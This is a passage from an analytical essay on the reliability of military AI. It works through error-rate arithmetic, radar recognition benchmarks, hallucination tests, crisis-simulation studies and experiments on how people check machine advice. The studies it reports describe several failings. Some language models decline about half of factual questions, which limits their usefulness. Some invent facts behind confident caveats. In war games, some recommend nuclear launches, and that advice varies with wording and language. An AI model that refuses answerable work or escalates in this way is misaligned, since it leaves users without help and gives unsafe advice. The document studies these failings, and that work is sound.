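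People also overrule correct outputs. Let r be the chance that the staff turn a correct label into a harmful decision, for example by deciding that a vehicle labelled "bus" is an armoured carrier. The total rate of harm is then

p × m + (1 − p) × r,

and the permitted error rate of the model becomes (t − r) / (m − r). With t at one in a million, m at 0.1 and r at one in 2 million, the model may err only about once in 200,000 decisions instead of once in 100,000. If r reaches one in a million, even a perfect model leaves no margin. Designers can avoid this for wrongful attacks by letting the officer reject the machine's nominations but not add to them. The officer may still reject a correct nomination, though, and leave a launcher free to fire.

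### More decisions at the same rate

The expected number of uncaught errors is N × p × m, where N is the number of decisions, so if p and m stay the same, ten times as many decisions produce ten times as many uncaught errors. Delseny and colleagues illustrate this with a car that fails to recognise one obstacle in 1,000. It fails 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it meets one obstacle an hour, and 60 times as often in a city, where it meets one a minute.

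Suppose a force makes 10,000 decisions a day and one in a million results in an uncaught error. It can expect one such error about every 100 days, or every 10 days if it makes 100,000 decisions a day. To get back to one every 100 days, developers would have to cut the model's error rate to a tenth, and testers would need ten times as many error-free trials to show it. If the staff also had less time for each picture and m rose from 0.1 to 0.6, there would be about six uncaught errors every 10 days, sixty times the original rate, with no change in the model.

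## Experiments on the models

The calculations above assumed the model's error rate. Laboratory experiments can measure it, but only under the conditions researchers choose to test. In one recent set of radar tests, a change of scenery raised a model's error rate more than twentyfold. Language models, which already help armed forces select targets, can produce different advice on a nuclear crisis when someone asks the same question twice.

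### Radar pictures in new places

Radar works at night and through cloud, so armed forces have long wanted software that recognises vehicles in radar images. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested such software mainly on MSTAR, an American collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Its standard test is easy because the training and test images were taken under similar conditions. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) reports that the radar looks down at 17 degrees in the training images and 15 degrees in the test images, with little else changed. Good models now score nearly 99 per cent. Most of the public images also come from one grassy site, so a model can do well partly by recognising the background.

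Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, describe these weaknesses and present a harder test from China's National University of Defense Technology. A drone photographed 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil, at four downward angles and in two radar bands. This produced 194,324 pictures. The researchers trained ten classifiers and tested each one first on familiar conditions and then on conditions that they had kept out of its training set. Three of the ten show the pattern:

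| Percentage of vehicles correctly identified | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt | HDANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 96.4 | 96.0 | 89.1 |
| Trained on one radar band, tested on another | 89.2 | 88.4 | 79.5 |
| Trained at 15 degrees, tested at 60 | 20.5 | 21.3 | 12.3 |
| Trained on open ground, tested in city, factory and woodland | 19.5 | 16.5 | 33.6 |
| The woodland pictures alone | 2.7 | 4.2 | 27.6 |

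SARATR-X, the most accurate model in familiar conditions, barely beats the 2.5 per cent expected from guessing among 40 types when the vehicles are in woodland. Trees hide parts of the vehicle and add reflections of their own. HDANet, which also learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings, is seven points less accurate than SARATR-X in familiar conditions but ten times as accurate in woodland, so a buyer who compared only the scores from familiar conditions would choose the worse model for woodland.

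Some of the decline may come from the smaller training set, since the open-ground set has about 20,000 pictures and the familiar one about 68,000. But SARATR-X scored 85.2 per cent in another familiar test with only 18,000 training pictures and 50 types of vehicle. The new landscape therefore accounts for most of the loss, which is severe, whereas a new radar band reduces the model's accuracy only modestly.

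The test is still easier than war would be, because the vehicles stood apart from one another, nobody camouflaged them, and most flights took place on dry nights with light wind. On the other hand, a force that expected to fight in forests would train its model on forest pictures. The low scores apply to a force that has not done so because it lacks the pictures or did not expect to fight there.

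The gap remains in newer work. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) reports results on twelve benchmarks, but its analysis of disturbances concentrates on speckle, the grainy noise in radar images. The paper acknowledges that it does not yet establish robustness to a change of sensor or resolution, to geometric distortion or to changes over time. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, counts noise, partly hidden targets and jamming under robustness, but puts new sensors and unseen imaging conditions under "adaptability and generalization". This terminology is part of the difficulty, because it allows a developer to report good robustness without having tried the model on another radar.

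### What an average conceals

Suppose that 98 per cent of the pictures in a test set are clear and a classifier gets 97 per cent of them right. The other 2 per cent show snow, and it gets 30 per cent of those right. The average is

0.98 × 97 + 0.02 × 30 ≈ 95.7 per cent.

A unit that uses this classifier in a winter campaign gets 30 per cent accuracy. The average accuracy applies to the test set's mixture of weather, which differs from the mixture the unit faces.

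Averages also steer development away from the problem, because a team with a deadline and a target for the average will work on the clear pictures. Improving the score on those from 97 to 98 raises the average by 0.98 points. To gain as much from the snow pictures, the team would have to raise their score from 30 to 79.

In a real example from the radar experiments, woodland makes up only about 5 per cent of the pictures in the new-scenery test, so even perfect recognition in woodland would raise SARATR-X's average on that test by only about five points, from 19.5 to 24.6.

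Worst-group accuracy corrects for this by reporting the lowest score among the conditions:

A_worst = min(A₁, A₂, … A_K),

where A₁ to A_K are the accuracies in K groups of pictures, such as clear, hazy and snowy. The snow example scores 30 by this measure. Its weakness is that somebody has to define the groups. If no one has labelled which pictures show dusk, a failure at dusk stays hidden inside the other groups. Small groups also give imprecise figures. In a test set of 10,000 pictures, only 200 would show snow, and the 95 per cent margin of error on a score of 30 would be about six points either way.

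### Defences against deception

Liu and colleagues left artificial disturbances out of their radar test, so it does not measure how the model performs against an opponent who tries to deceive it. Brink, van Stijn and colleagues review defences against such deception in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO. They did not test the defences, and they focus mainly on cybersecurity, but many of the methods come from image recognition. They found 24 papers on such defences from 2014 and 5,415 from 2023, and complain that authors often present small changes to existing methods as breakthroughs.

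The most studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers add deceptive pictures with the correct labels to the training set. It would work very well if they knew every deception the model would meet. Since they do not, the result depends on how well their examples represent the enemy's. Brink and colleagues recommend repeating the training as new deceptions appear. If an enemy keeps a new pattern back for the first day of an offensive, the strike cell can retrain its model against that pattern only after it has been used.

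Another family of defences hides how the model's output responds to small changes in its input, information that many attacks rely on. These defences made the attacks of the time less successful. Researchers then developed attacks that made the defences ineffective, and showed that an attacker might develop an attack on a substitute model instead. Brink and colleagues consider such defences useless against an opponent with full access to the model, though the defences still offer some protection against other opponents.

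Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours in a picture and smooths out differences between neighbouring pixels, which leaves an attacker less room for subtle changes. In the original tests, some attacks failed and others lost much of their effect. Comparing the model's outputs before and after squeezing can also expose a doctored picture. But squeezing discards detail, and in haze that detail might be what distinguishes a bus from an armoured carrier. Developers can instead combine several models' outputs by voting, so that an attacker has to fool several models at once. This takes more computing power, and it helps less if the models share a weakness.

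A classifier that withstands every attack testers try may still fail against a stronger one. Accuracy under the strongest attack tried is therefore an upper limit on accuracy against the best possible attack. Certified accuracy gives a lower limit, because it counts a picture only if the model labels it correctly and a mathematical proof shows that no change up to a stated size can alter the label. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier is right on 960 of 1,000 untouched pictures and on 520 under the strongest known attack, and that a proof covers 310. Its true accuracy against the worst change of that size lies between 31 and 52 per cent.

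The certificate is the strongest of these measures but also the narrowest. It usually covers tiny changes to the pixels, and a pattern that covers a tank's roof is a large change. An officer preparing for winter can reasonably ask the supplier today for the model's score on snow, but current methods are unlikely to provide the certificate for paint that an officer facing painted tanks would want.

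### Recognising what is unfamiliar

A classifier that could detect images unlike its training data might withhold a label for them. The radar tests report only overall accuracy, so they do not measure this ability. Recent tests of language models do measure it, using questions about things that do not exist.

*PhantomBench* (2026) compares different ways of asking such questions. The models made up a meaning 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what an invented term means, but erred only 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether the term exists. An analyst who asks what a missile brigade does is thus more likely to be misled than one who first asks whether the brigade exists. Error rates ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3, neither of which is among the newest models. The models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real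 ones.

That side effect can be serious. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares two older models that each gave acceptable answers to 38.8 per cent of its questions. Gemma-2-9B invented answers to 58.7 per cent and almost never declined. Llama-3.1-8B declined nearly a third and invented answers to 30 per cent. Llama's caution makes it clearly safer, and it still gave as many acceptable answers as Gemma. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of all the questions, which severely limits their usefulness.

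Abstention can also change which model looks best. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. Of five models, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of answers containing an invented package (2.15 per cent) but the highest share of invented packages among those it named (5.02 per cent). It refused nearly a third of the requests, and each refusal counted as an answer without an invented package. A programme needs the second figure to judge how often the model is wrong when it does answer.

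### Where the HalluLens figures come from

Kane and Chaudhry support their warning about unevaluated models with figures from the HalluLens benchmark. They write that frontier models hallucinate (state invented facts) on about 27 to 85 per cent of short factual queries and invent answers about non-existent entities in up to 94 per cent of cases. The figures are genuine, but they come from older and often much smaller models, and the first range does not refer to all queries.

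Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, tested 13 models, all from 2024. They generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, which the models had presumably seen in training, and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. The range of 27 to 85 per cent is the share of wrong answers among those a model attempted. The last column below comes from a separate test with made-up names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. The share of wrong answers among all questions follows from the other published figures:

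| Model | Refused | Wrong, of answers attempted | Wrong, of all questions | Accepted a made-up name as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57% | 27% | 12% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 48% | 8% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 43% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 85% | 73% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 8% | 81% | 75% | 95% |

The figures of 85 and 94 per cent (94.74 before rounding) are for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, small open models that few people would have called frontier models even in 2024. GPT-4o, which was a frontier model then, got 43 per cent of the questions wrong. That error rate is high enough to support Kane and Chaudhry's argument that the Pentagon should evaluate models before it fields them, but it is less than half the figure at the top of their range.

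The questions also tested memory, whereas an intelligence analyst often gives the model a report to summarise. Bang and colleagues cite a public leaderboard on which GPT-4o, as of December 2024, introduced unsupported statements into only 1.5 per cent of its summaries. The danger remains when an analyst asks a question that the report does not answer. In another test they describe, models often gave a wrong answer with undue confidence when they should have replied that the answer was not in the document.

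Some models hedged but still got the facts wrong. When asked about a nonexistent plant, a Claude model described it as a flowering species native to Mexico and added that this was all it could "confidently provide". This caveat would reassure a reader that the false description was reliable.

### Whether newer models do better

The top score has risen on AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero in the first results, and that the best reached 13. By April 2026 the leading score in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 33. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra led with 44 in September.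 The benchmark may have changed between these dates, but the rise is too large to dismiss.

A model can score highly and still make many errors. In September Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67 per cent of the questions correctly and scored 43. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits its range and zero point, the model answered about 24 per cent of the questions incorrectly and declined about 9 per cent, so roughly a quarter of the answers it attempted were wrong. The questions are deliberately hard, so this share should be lower in routine staff work, but these results do not show by how much.

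Other tests show less progress. The best of the five 2026 models in the software-package experiment invented 3.63 per cent of the packages it named, almost the same as the 3.59 per cent of the best model in 2024. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models in long exchanges about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, where the average rate of invention fell from 71.8 per cent for GPT-5 to 58.8 per cent for GPT-5.2. Web search helped more than the newer version did, cutting the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 60 to 30 per cent, although the rate rose slightly on programming questions. Neither test included the leading models of autumn 2026. A classified network may not allow searches of the open web, in which case the lower rate with search would not apply.

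### Advice that changes in a crisis

Advice on a crisis often has no agreed correct answer, so researchers test whether a model gives the same advice each time. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) had five models advise the American president on a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. They collected 20 answers at a time and scored how much each pair differed in meaning. Identical texts score 0, texts with synonyms swapped about 0.08, and texts with a deliberately altered meaning about 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a real difference, and all five models exceeded that threshold. One pair of GPT-4's answers scored 0.73. In one answer, GPT-4 advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer, and in the other it advised authorising non-lethal force and spending $200 million to speed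 up automated defences.

Much of this variation comes from "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. The researchers set it to zero and reworded the question without changing its meaning. The advice still varied about as much as it does for a fixed question at a temperature of 0.2, which is much less than at the usual setting of 1. The abstract's statement that rewording can matter more than temperature gives a stronger impression than this part of the results supports. Variation from rewording is still harder to remove, because a staff can fix the temperature but cannot make every officer phrase a question the same way.

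The models in that experiment are now old, but later ones also give inconsistent answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the team varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times. In the crisis scenarios, where the choices ranged from no escalation to using nuclear weapons, a model's five answers all agreed on only 43 per cent of the prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

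Agreement among all five runs is a strict measure. If a model gave its favourite answer 84.5 per cent of the time on every prompt, all five runs would agree on

0.845⁵ ≈ 0.43

of the prompts, exactly the share that Jensen and colleagues found. Such a model would also agree with itself in at least four runs on about 83 per cent of prompts, but the real figure is 67. The instability must therefore be concentrated in some of the scenarios, which are presumably the ones where the decision is difficult and a commander would most want advice. The researchers also shuffled the order of the options for each run, so part of the disagreement may come from the order. In the crisis scenarios, at least, the models did not strongly prefer any position on the list.

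Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models, giving the same answer in all five runs on 72 per cent of the crisis prompts, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. DeepSeek was consistent on only 25 per cent of the prompts. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and strikes by 8.3 percentage points, while most of the other models changed little. The country being advised made a larger difference, with the rate averaging 31 per cent across the models for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. This may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. They also have no answers from human experts to compare with the models' answers.

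Language can have a much larger effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same fictional conflict in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. In a version where neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched nuclear weapons in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When it was already winning in another version, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs. Telling it to reason only in English raised this to 93 per cent, while telling it to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, gave 37 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese, but its launch rate rose from 53 per cent in English to 100 per cent in French and Portuguese. Five other models launched in nearly all conditions.

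Touchent designed the game so that launching always won and the enemy could not retaliate, told the models that their leaders expected victory, and did not mention civilians. Each percentage comes from 30 runs. The launch rates are therefore weak evidence of what a model would advise a real government. The contrast between languages is better evidence, because the strategic situation stayed the same, and it matters to an alliance whose members might ask the same model the same question in different languages.

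*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used longer simulations, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Under pressure the models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. Two governments advised by such models could each receive advice that was reasonable by itself and still push each other to escalate.

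### From the laboratory to a war

A single experiment can refute the claim that a model never fails in a certain way. SARATR-X does fail in woodland, and an armed force that wants to use it there should not need a second demonstration. How often such a failure will occur in a war is another matter. The overall error rate is

E = Σ wₖeₖ,

where eₖ is the error rate in condition k and wₖ is the share of decisions made in that condition. Experiments measure eₖ. The weather, the theatre and the enemy determine wₖ. For the classifier in the snow example, E is 4.3 per cent if snow covers 2 per cent of the pictures and 36.5 per cent if it covers half of them, and no further work in the laboratory would tell a commander which of the two to expect.

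Untested conditions have no measured eₖ, so a good laboratory score cannot rule out failure in them. A reported weakness is therefore usually firmer evidence than a reported strength. Military exercises come closer than laboratory tests to the real mixture of conditions, and they include the people who are supposed to notice when the model's label is wrong.

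## Experiments on people who check the machine

Several research teams have tested how people respond to a machine's advice, usually by making some of it wrong on purpose. None reported m, the share of the machine's errors that people miss, but two published enough other figures to estimate it. The estimates range from about 0.3 for American officer cadets to about 0.8 for online volunteers.

### How a checker goes wrong

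Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

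Automation bias does not explain every uncaught error. An analyst who looks at a hazy picture of a bus may take it for an armoured carrier before seeing any label. Suppose that there are only two possible answers, and that the person judges first and then sees the machine's answer. Let e be the share of the machine's errors on which the person has already made the same mistake, and d the share of the other errors on which the person drops a correct answer to follow the machine. If people keep a wrong answer that the machine confirms, as they nearly always do, then

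m = e + (1 − e) × d.

A checker who never defers to the machine (d = 0) still misses a share e of its errors. An armed force can therefore improve a check by making people better at the task or less likely to defer.

### Simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked volunteers to decide whether to fire missiles from a simulated drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as containing enemies and four as containing civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember which mark it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant confirmed or reversed the first answer and then chose whether to fire. The instructions reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot told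 them that it could be wrong, but not that its opinions were random. It disagreed with the participant in half of the rounds, so it was right half of the time.

The first experiment had 135 participants, drawn from a university. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds. When the robot contradicted them, they reversed 58.3 per cent of their answers, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. If c is the share of wrong first answers that they corrected after a contradiction, these figures give two equations:

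0.721d + 0.279c = 0.583

0.721(1 − d) + 0.279c = 0.538

Solving gives d ≈ 0.53 and c ≈ 0.72, so the participants gave up about half of their correct answers when the robot wrongly contradicted them, but followed it more often when it was right. With e at 0.28, m is about 0.66.

Over all rounds, the participants' final answers were right about 63 per cent of the time. That was better than the robot's 50 per cent, so the human check removed errors, but worse than the 72 per cent the same people achieved before they heard the robot's opinion.

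The 423 people in the second experiment, which was run online, did worse. They reversed 67.3 per cent of the answers that the machine contradicted, and their accuracy in those rounds fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The same calculation gives an m of about 0.8. This estimate is less reliable because it implies that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, while Holbrook and colleagues report the reverse. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 65.1 per cent of their answers when a plain machine contradicted them through a text box, and about 68 per cent when a talking humanoid did.

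This can fairly be called overtrust, but the participants had reasons for it. Those who reversed an answer had rated their confidence in it at about 50 out of 100, compared with 66 or 67 for those who kept theirs. Following a competent partner is sensible for someone who is close to guessing, and in the second experiment people rated the robot as more capable than themselves. They also received no feedback that could have corrected that belief. They did show some caution, as people who had first identified civilians were harder to sway than those who had first identified enemies.

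The task tested memory, whereas an analyst in the strike cell can look at the picture again. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures and recommend repeating the work with soldiers.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

A larger experiment let people check the evidence themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, taught about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no advice.

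People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. Random advice contradicts a two-way answer about half the time, so they switched in roughly 46 per cent of the cases where the advice contradicted them, somewhat less often than the drone volunteers did. Horowitz and Kahn pooled right and wrong advice, so a miss fraction cannot be calculated from this figure.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know who defers to AI. Among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent. It rose to 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The pattern fits their theory, but people who ignore all advice, good and bad, would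 also change fewer answers. The estimate for the most knowledgeable also rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. And participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 when practising, where guessing would give 2.5, so most had little judgement of their own to weigh against the AI's advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of switching to the AI's advice when it was wrong (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), against 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

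It would be a mistake to use 8.3 per cent as the miss fraction, because it leaves out the cadets who had already made the same error themselves. In practice, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent. If they did equally well in the easier test rounds, e was 0.23 for the cadets and 0.48 for the public, and m was

0.23 + 0.083 ≈ 0.31 for the cadets,

0.48 + 0.182 ≈ 0.66 for the public.

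The article's headline figures are even lower, at 3.9 per cent of trials for cadets and 9 per cent for the public. These are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was correct and automation bias could not occur.

The figures for algorithm aversion have the opposite problem. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. For the cadets this was 229 of 516, but the count appears to include every trial in which the cadet already had the right answer. If 77 per cent of the cadets were right at first, that accounts for about 200 of the 229. The other 30 or so are real rejections, out of about 60 trials in which correct advice contradicted the cadet. On this estimate, the cadets distinguished correct advice from wrong advice rather well, accepting about half of the correct advice that contradicted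 them but only a ninth of the wrong advice.

### Soldiers who discounted the machine

The largest recent experiment with military personnel found no automation bias. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information.

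This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to machines. But the experiment measured approvals, which are not enough to calculate m. Suppose the AI nominates 100 targets, 10 of them wrongly, and officers approve 60 at random. On average they approve 6 of the 10 errors, so m is 0.6, even though they have shown no ability to tell good nominations from bad ones. If they approve 80 at random, m rises to 0.8. General distrust lowers m by making officers reject good nominations along with bad ones.

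Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, an Australian team, tested a simpler kind of assistance in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They showed 81 officer cadets short films in which a stranger approached or walked past friendly troops. In one series the stranger carried a rifle or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone. The cadets controlled a remote weapon and could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films had correct AI labels on the objects, some had incorrect labels, and some had none. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions.

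If the labels had no influence, d was zero and m was the cadets' own error rate. The machine's mistakes would then do little harm, but its correct labels would not improve the cadets' decisions either. However, each cadet saw 12 films, so there were fewer than 1,000 decisions, and differences of a few percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The team's full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), limits the conclusion to relatively straightforward situations in which people are confident of what they see. That condition probably explains much of the contrast with the drone volunteers, who were unsure of what they had seen.

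People seem especially resistant to moral advice from machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, one participant wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and nobody in the group with a robot adviser described following it blindly. These comments reflect what participants believed about their own decisions, but people may adopt a machine's answer and sincerely give their own reasons for it, so the comments can't establish how many wrong recommendations participants accepted.

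These studies also provide little evidence about how well people check language models. The machines in the aircraft and drone experiments gave verdicts of a word or two, whereas a language model can surround a false claim with a page of plausible reasoning. No published experiment appears to have measured how many planted errors officers find in a briefing written by a language model.

### What the estimates mean for the model

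The rate of uncaught errors is p × m, so with the earlier invented target of one in a million decisions, each estimate of m sets a limit on the model's error rate, p:

| Who checks | e | d | m | Errors the model may make per million decisions | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 3.2 | 0.9 million |
| Public, same aircraft task | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 2.0 million |
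| Drone volunteers, first experiment | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 2.0 million |
| Drone volunteers, second experiment | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 million |
| Nobody | | | 1 | 1 | 3.0 million |

With cadets checking its output, the model can make about three times as many errors as it could with no check and still meet the same target. That helps, but the gain is small compared with the gap between today's models and an error rate of one in a million. A programme that assumed checkers miss 8.3 per cent of errors would allow the model 12 errors per million, and nearly 4 of them would get past the cadets.

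The public and the first group of drone volunteers have the same m for different reasons. The drone volunteers could do the task but deferred to the machine. Many members of the public could hardly do the task, so telling the public to trust themselves more would have achieved little.

All of these values are for errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not measure errors of omission, and the drone experiments could not either, because they presented every target for a decision. An officer cannot catch a launcher that never reaches the list, however carefully they check it, so m is 1 for that error. If half of the model's harmful errors are wrong nominations, with an m of 0.31, and half are missed launchers, the overall m is about 0.66.

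People who check a classifier can also add errors. If a far better aircraft classifier were wrong on 10 aircraft in 1,000, and people checked it exactly as the cadets did, they would catch about 7 of the 10 errors. But the cadets stuck to a wrong answer on roughly 30 of the 258 occasions when the advice was correct. At that rate, the checkers would overrule about 115 of the 990 correct answers, raising the total from 10 errors to 118. Cadets who knew the classifier's record would no doubt trust it more and overrule it less often, but they would also miss more of its errors.

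### Long watches and fading skills

In these experiments, half of the advice was wrong, and the cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes. An analyst monitoring a reliable classifier would work for much longer and see far fewer errors. If the classifier errs once in 100,000 vehicles and the analyst checks 1,000 a day, the analyst would see a mistake about once every 100 days.

There is some evidence that people become less careful when a machine is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If m rises as p falls, improving the model reduces uncaught errors by less than the fall in p would suggest. For example, if p halves while m doubles from 0.31 to 0.62, the number of uncaught errors stays the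 same.

Checkers may also learn the machine's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI continued to make its errors after the researchers took it away. In the third experiment, their errors did not decrease when the AI's help ended, and the bias spread to ambiguous items. The paper suggests that people may have learned a new classification rule from the AI's output. In the strike cell this would raise e, because an analyst who has learned to identify armoured carriers the way the classifier does no longer offers an independent opinion. It would also weaken a fail-stop design that hands the work back to the staff when the classifier shuts down.

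Neither result measures what happens to a trained crew over months of uneventful monitoring. In Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the founding head of the US Digital Service, argues that attention fades because nobody can concentrate on a job that is mostly doing nothing, and that skills decline until the operator can no longer supervise. This is plausible, but he supports it with a historical case rather than experimental data.

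### Which remedies have been tested

**Training.** The cadets' m was less than half that of the public, the largest difference in these studies. About half of the difference comes from the cadets' better recognition of aircraft and half from their lower tendency to give way. Kahn and colleagues think that military education, including lessons on AI, may be responsible, but they did not randomly assign anyone to training. The public sample also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets all came from one selective institution. Neither knowledge and experience of AI nor the practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice, so there is only weak support for general lessons about AI as a remedy. The case for practice at the task itself is more direct, because practice lowers e.

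**Stating how reliable the adviser is.** The aircraft experiments described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the advisers described as tested, while the comparison group from the public hardly distinguished between the two. The advice was right or wrong at random in both cases, so the label misled the cadets who relied on it, although Kahn and colleagues regard their response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. An accurate label would presumably help. A supplier's claims about testing are therefore part of the safety problem in the strike cell. None of these experiments tested a separate confidence score for each picture, which would be more useful to an analyst.

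More detailed information removed the Israeli participants' reluctance to accept the AI's recommendations, and the abstract reports more thoughtful evaluation. Approval rates cannot show whether the extra detail helped them spot wrong recommendations. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

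Participants in both the drone and the aircraft experiments committed to an answer before they saw any advice. The first group of drone volunteers still gave up about half of their correct answers, so this precaution is not enough when people are unsure. The precaution may have helped somewhat, but there was no comparison group that saw the advice first. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that force people to think analytically reduced overtrust in an AI that helped to plan healthy meals. For life-or-death decisions, they propose trying a compulsory pause before the advice appears, or showing advice only on request.

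Extra time helps people check a machine only when there is still something to check. The drone volunteers could look at the final picture for as long as they liked, but the mark they needed to remember was no longer visible. In the study of 9,000 adults, people changed their answers on an AI's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time. Those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure.

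**A second reviewer.** None of these experiments tested one, but the cadets' figures suggest what to expect. If two cadets failed independently, the pair would miss 0.31 × 0.31, or about 10 per cent of the machine's errors. If instead the same pictures mislead both of them and only their tendency to give way is independent, the pair would miss

0.23 + 0.77 × 0.11² ≈ 0.24,

which is a modest gain for twice the staff.

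### Whether approval is a safeguard

Dickerson calls a person whose only function is to approve a machine's actions "not a safeguard but a design failure". His main example is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine whose operators had to confirm that treatment should continue. The machine stopped so often, with such poorly explained messages, that operators got used to pressing a key to proceed. Software faults led to six overdoses, three of them fatal.

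This goes too far as a statement about all human checks. Even the least successful drone volunteers caught around a fifth of the robot's errors, and the cadets caught more than two thirds. But those people had seen the evidence and formed an opinion before they saw the machine's answer. The Therac-25 operators had an unclear message and a key to press. An officer who is shown the words "armoured carrier" and an approval button is in a position much closer to theirs than to the cadets', and these experiments don't support assuming an m of 0.3 for that officer.

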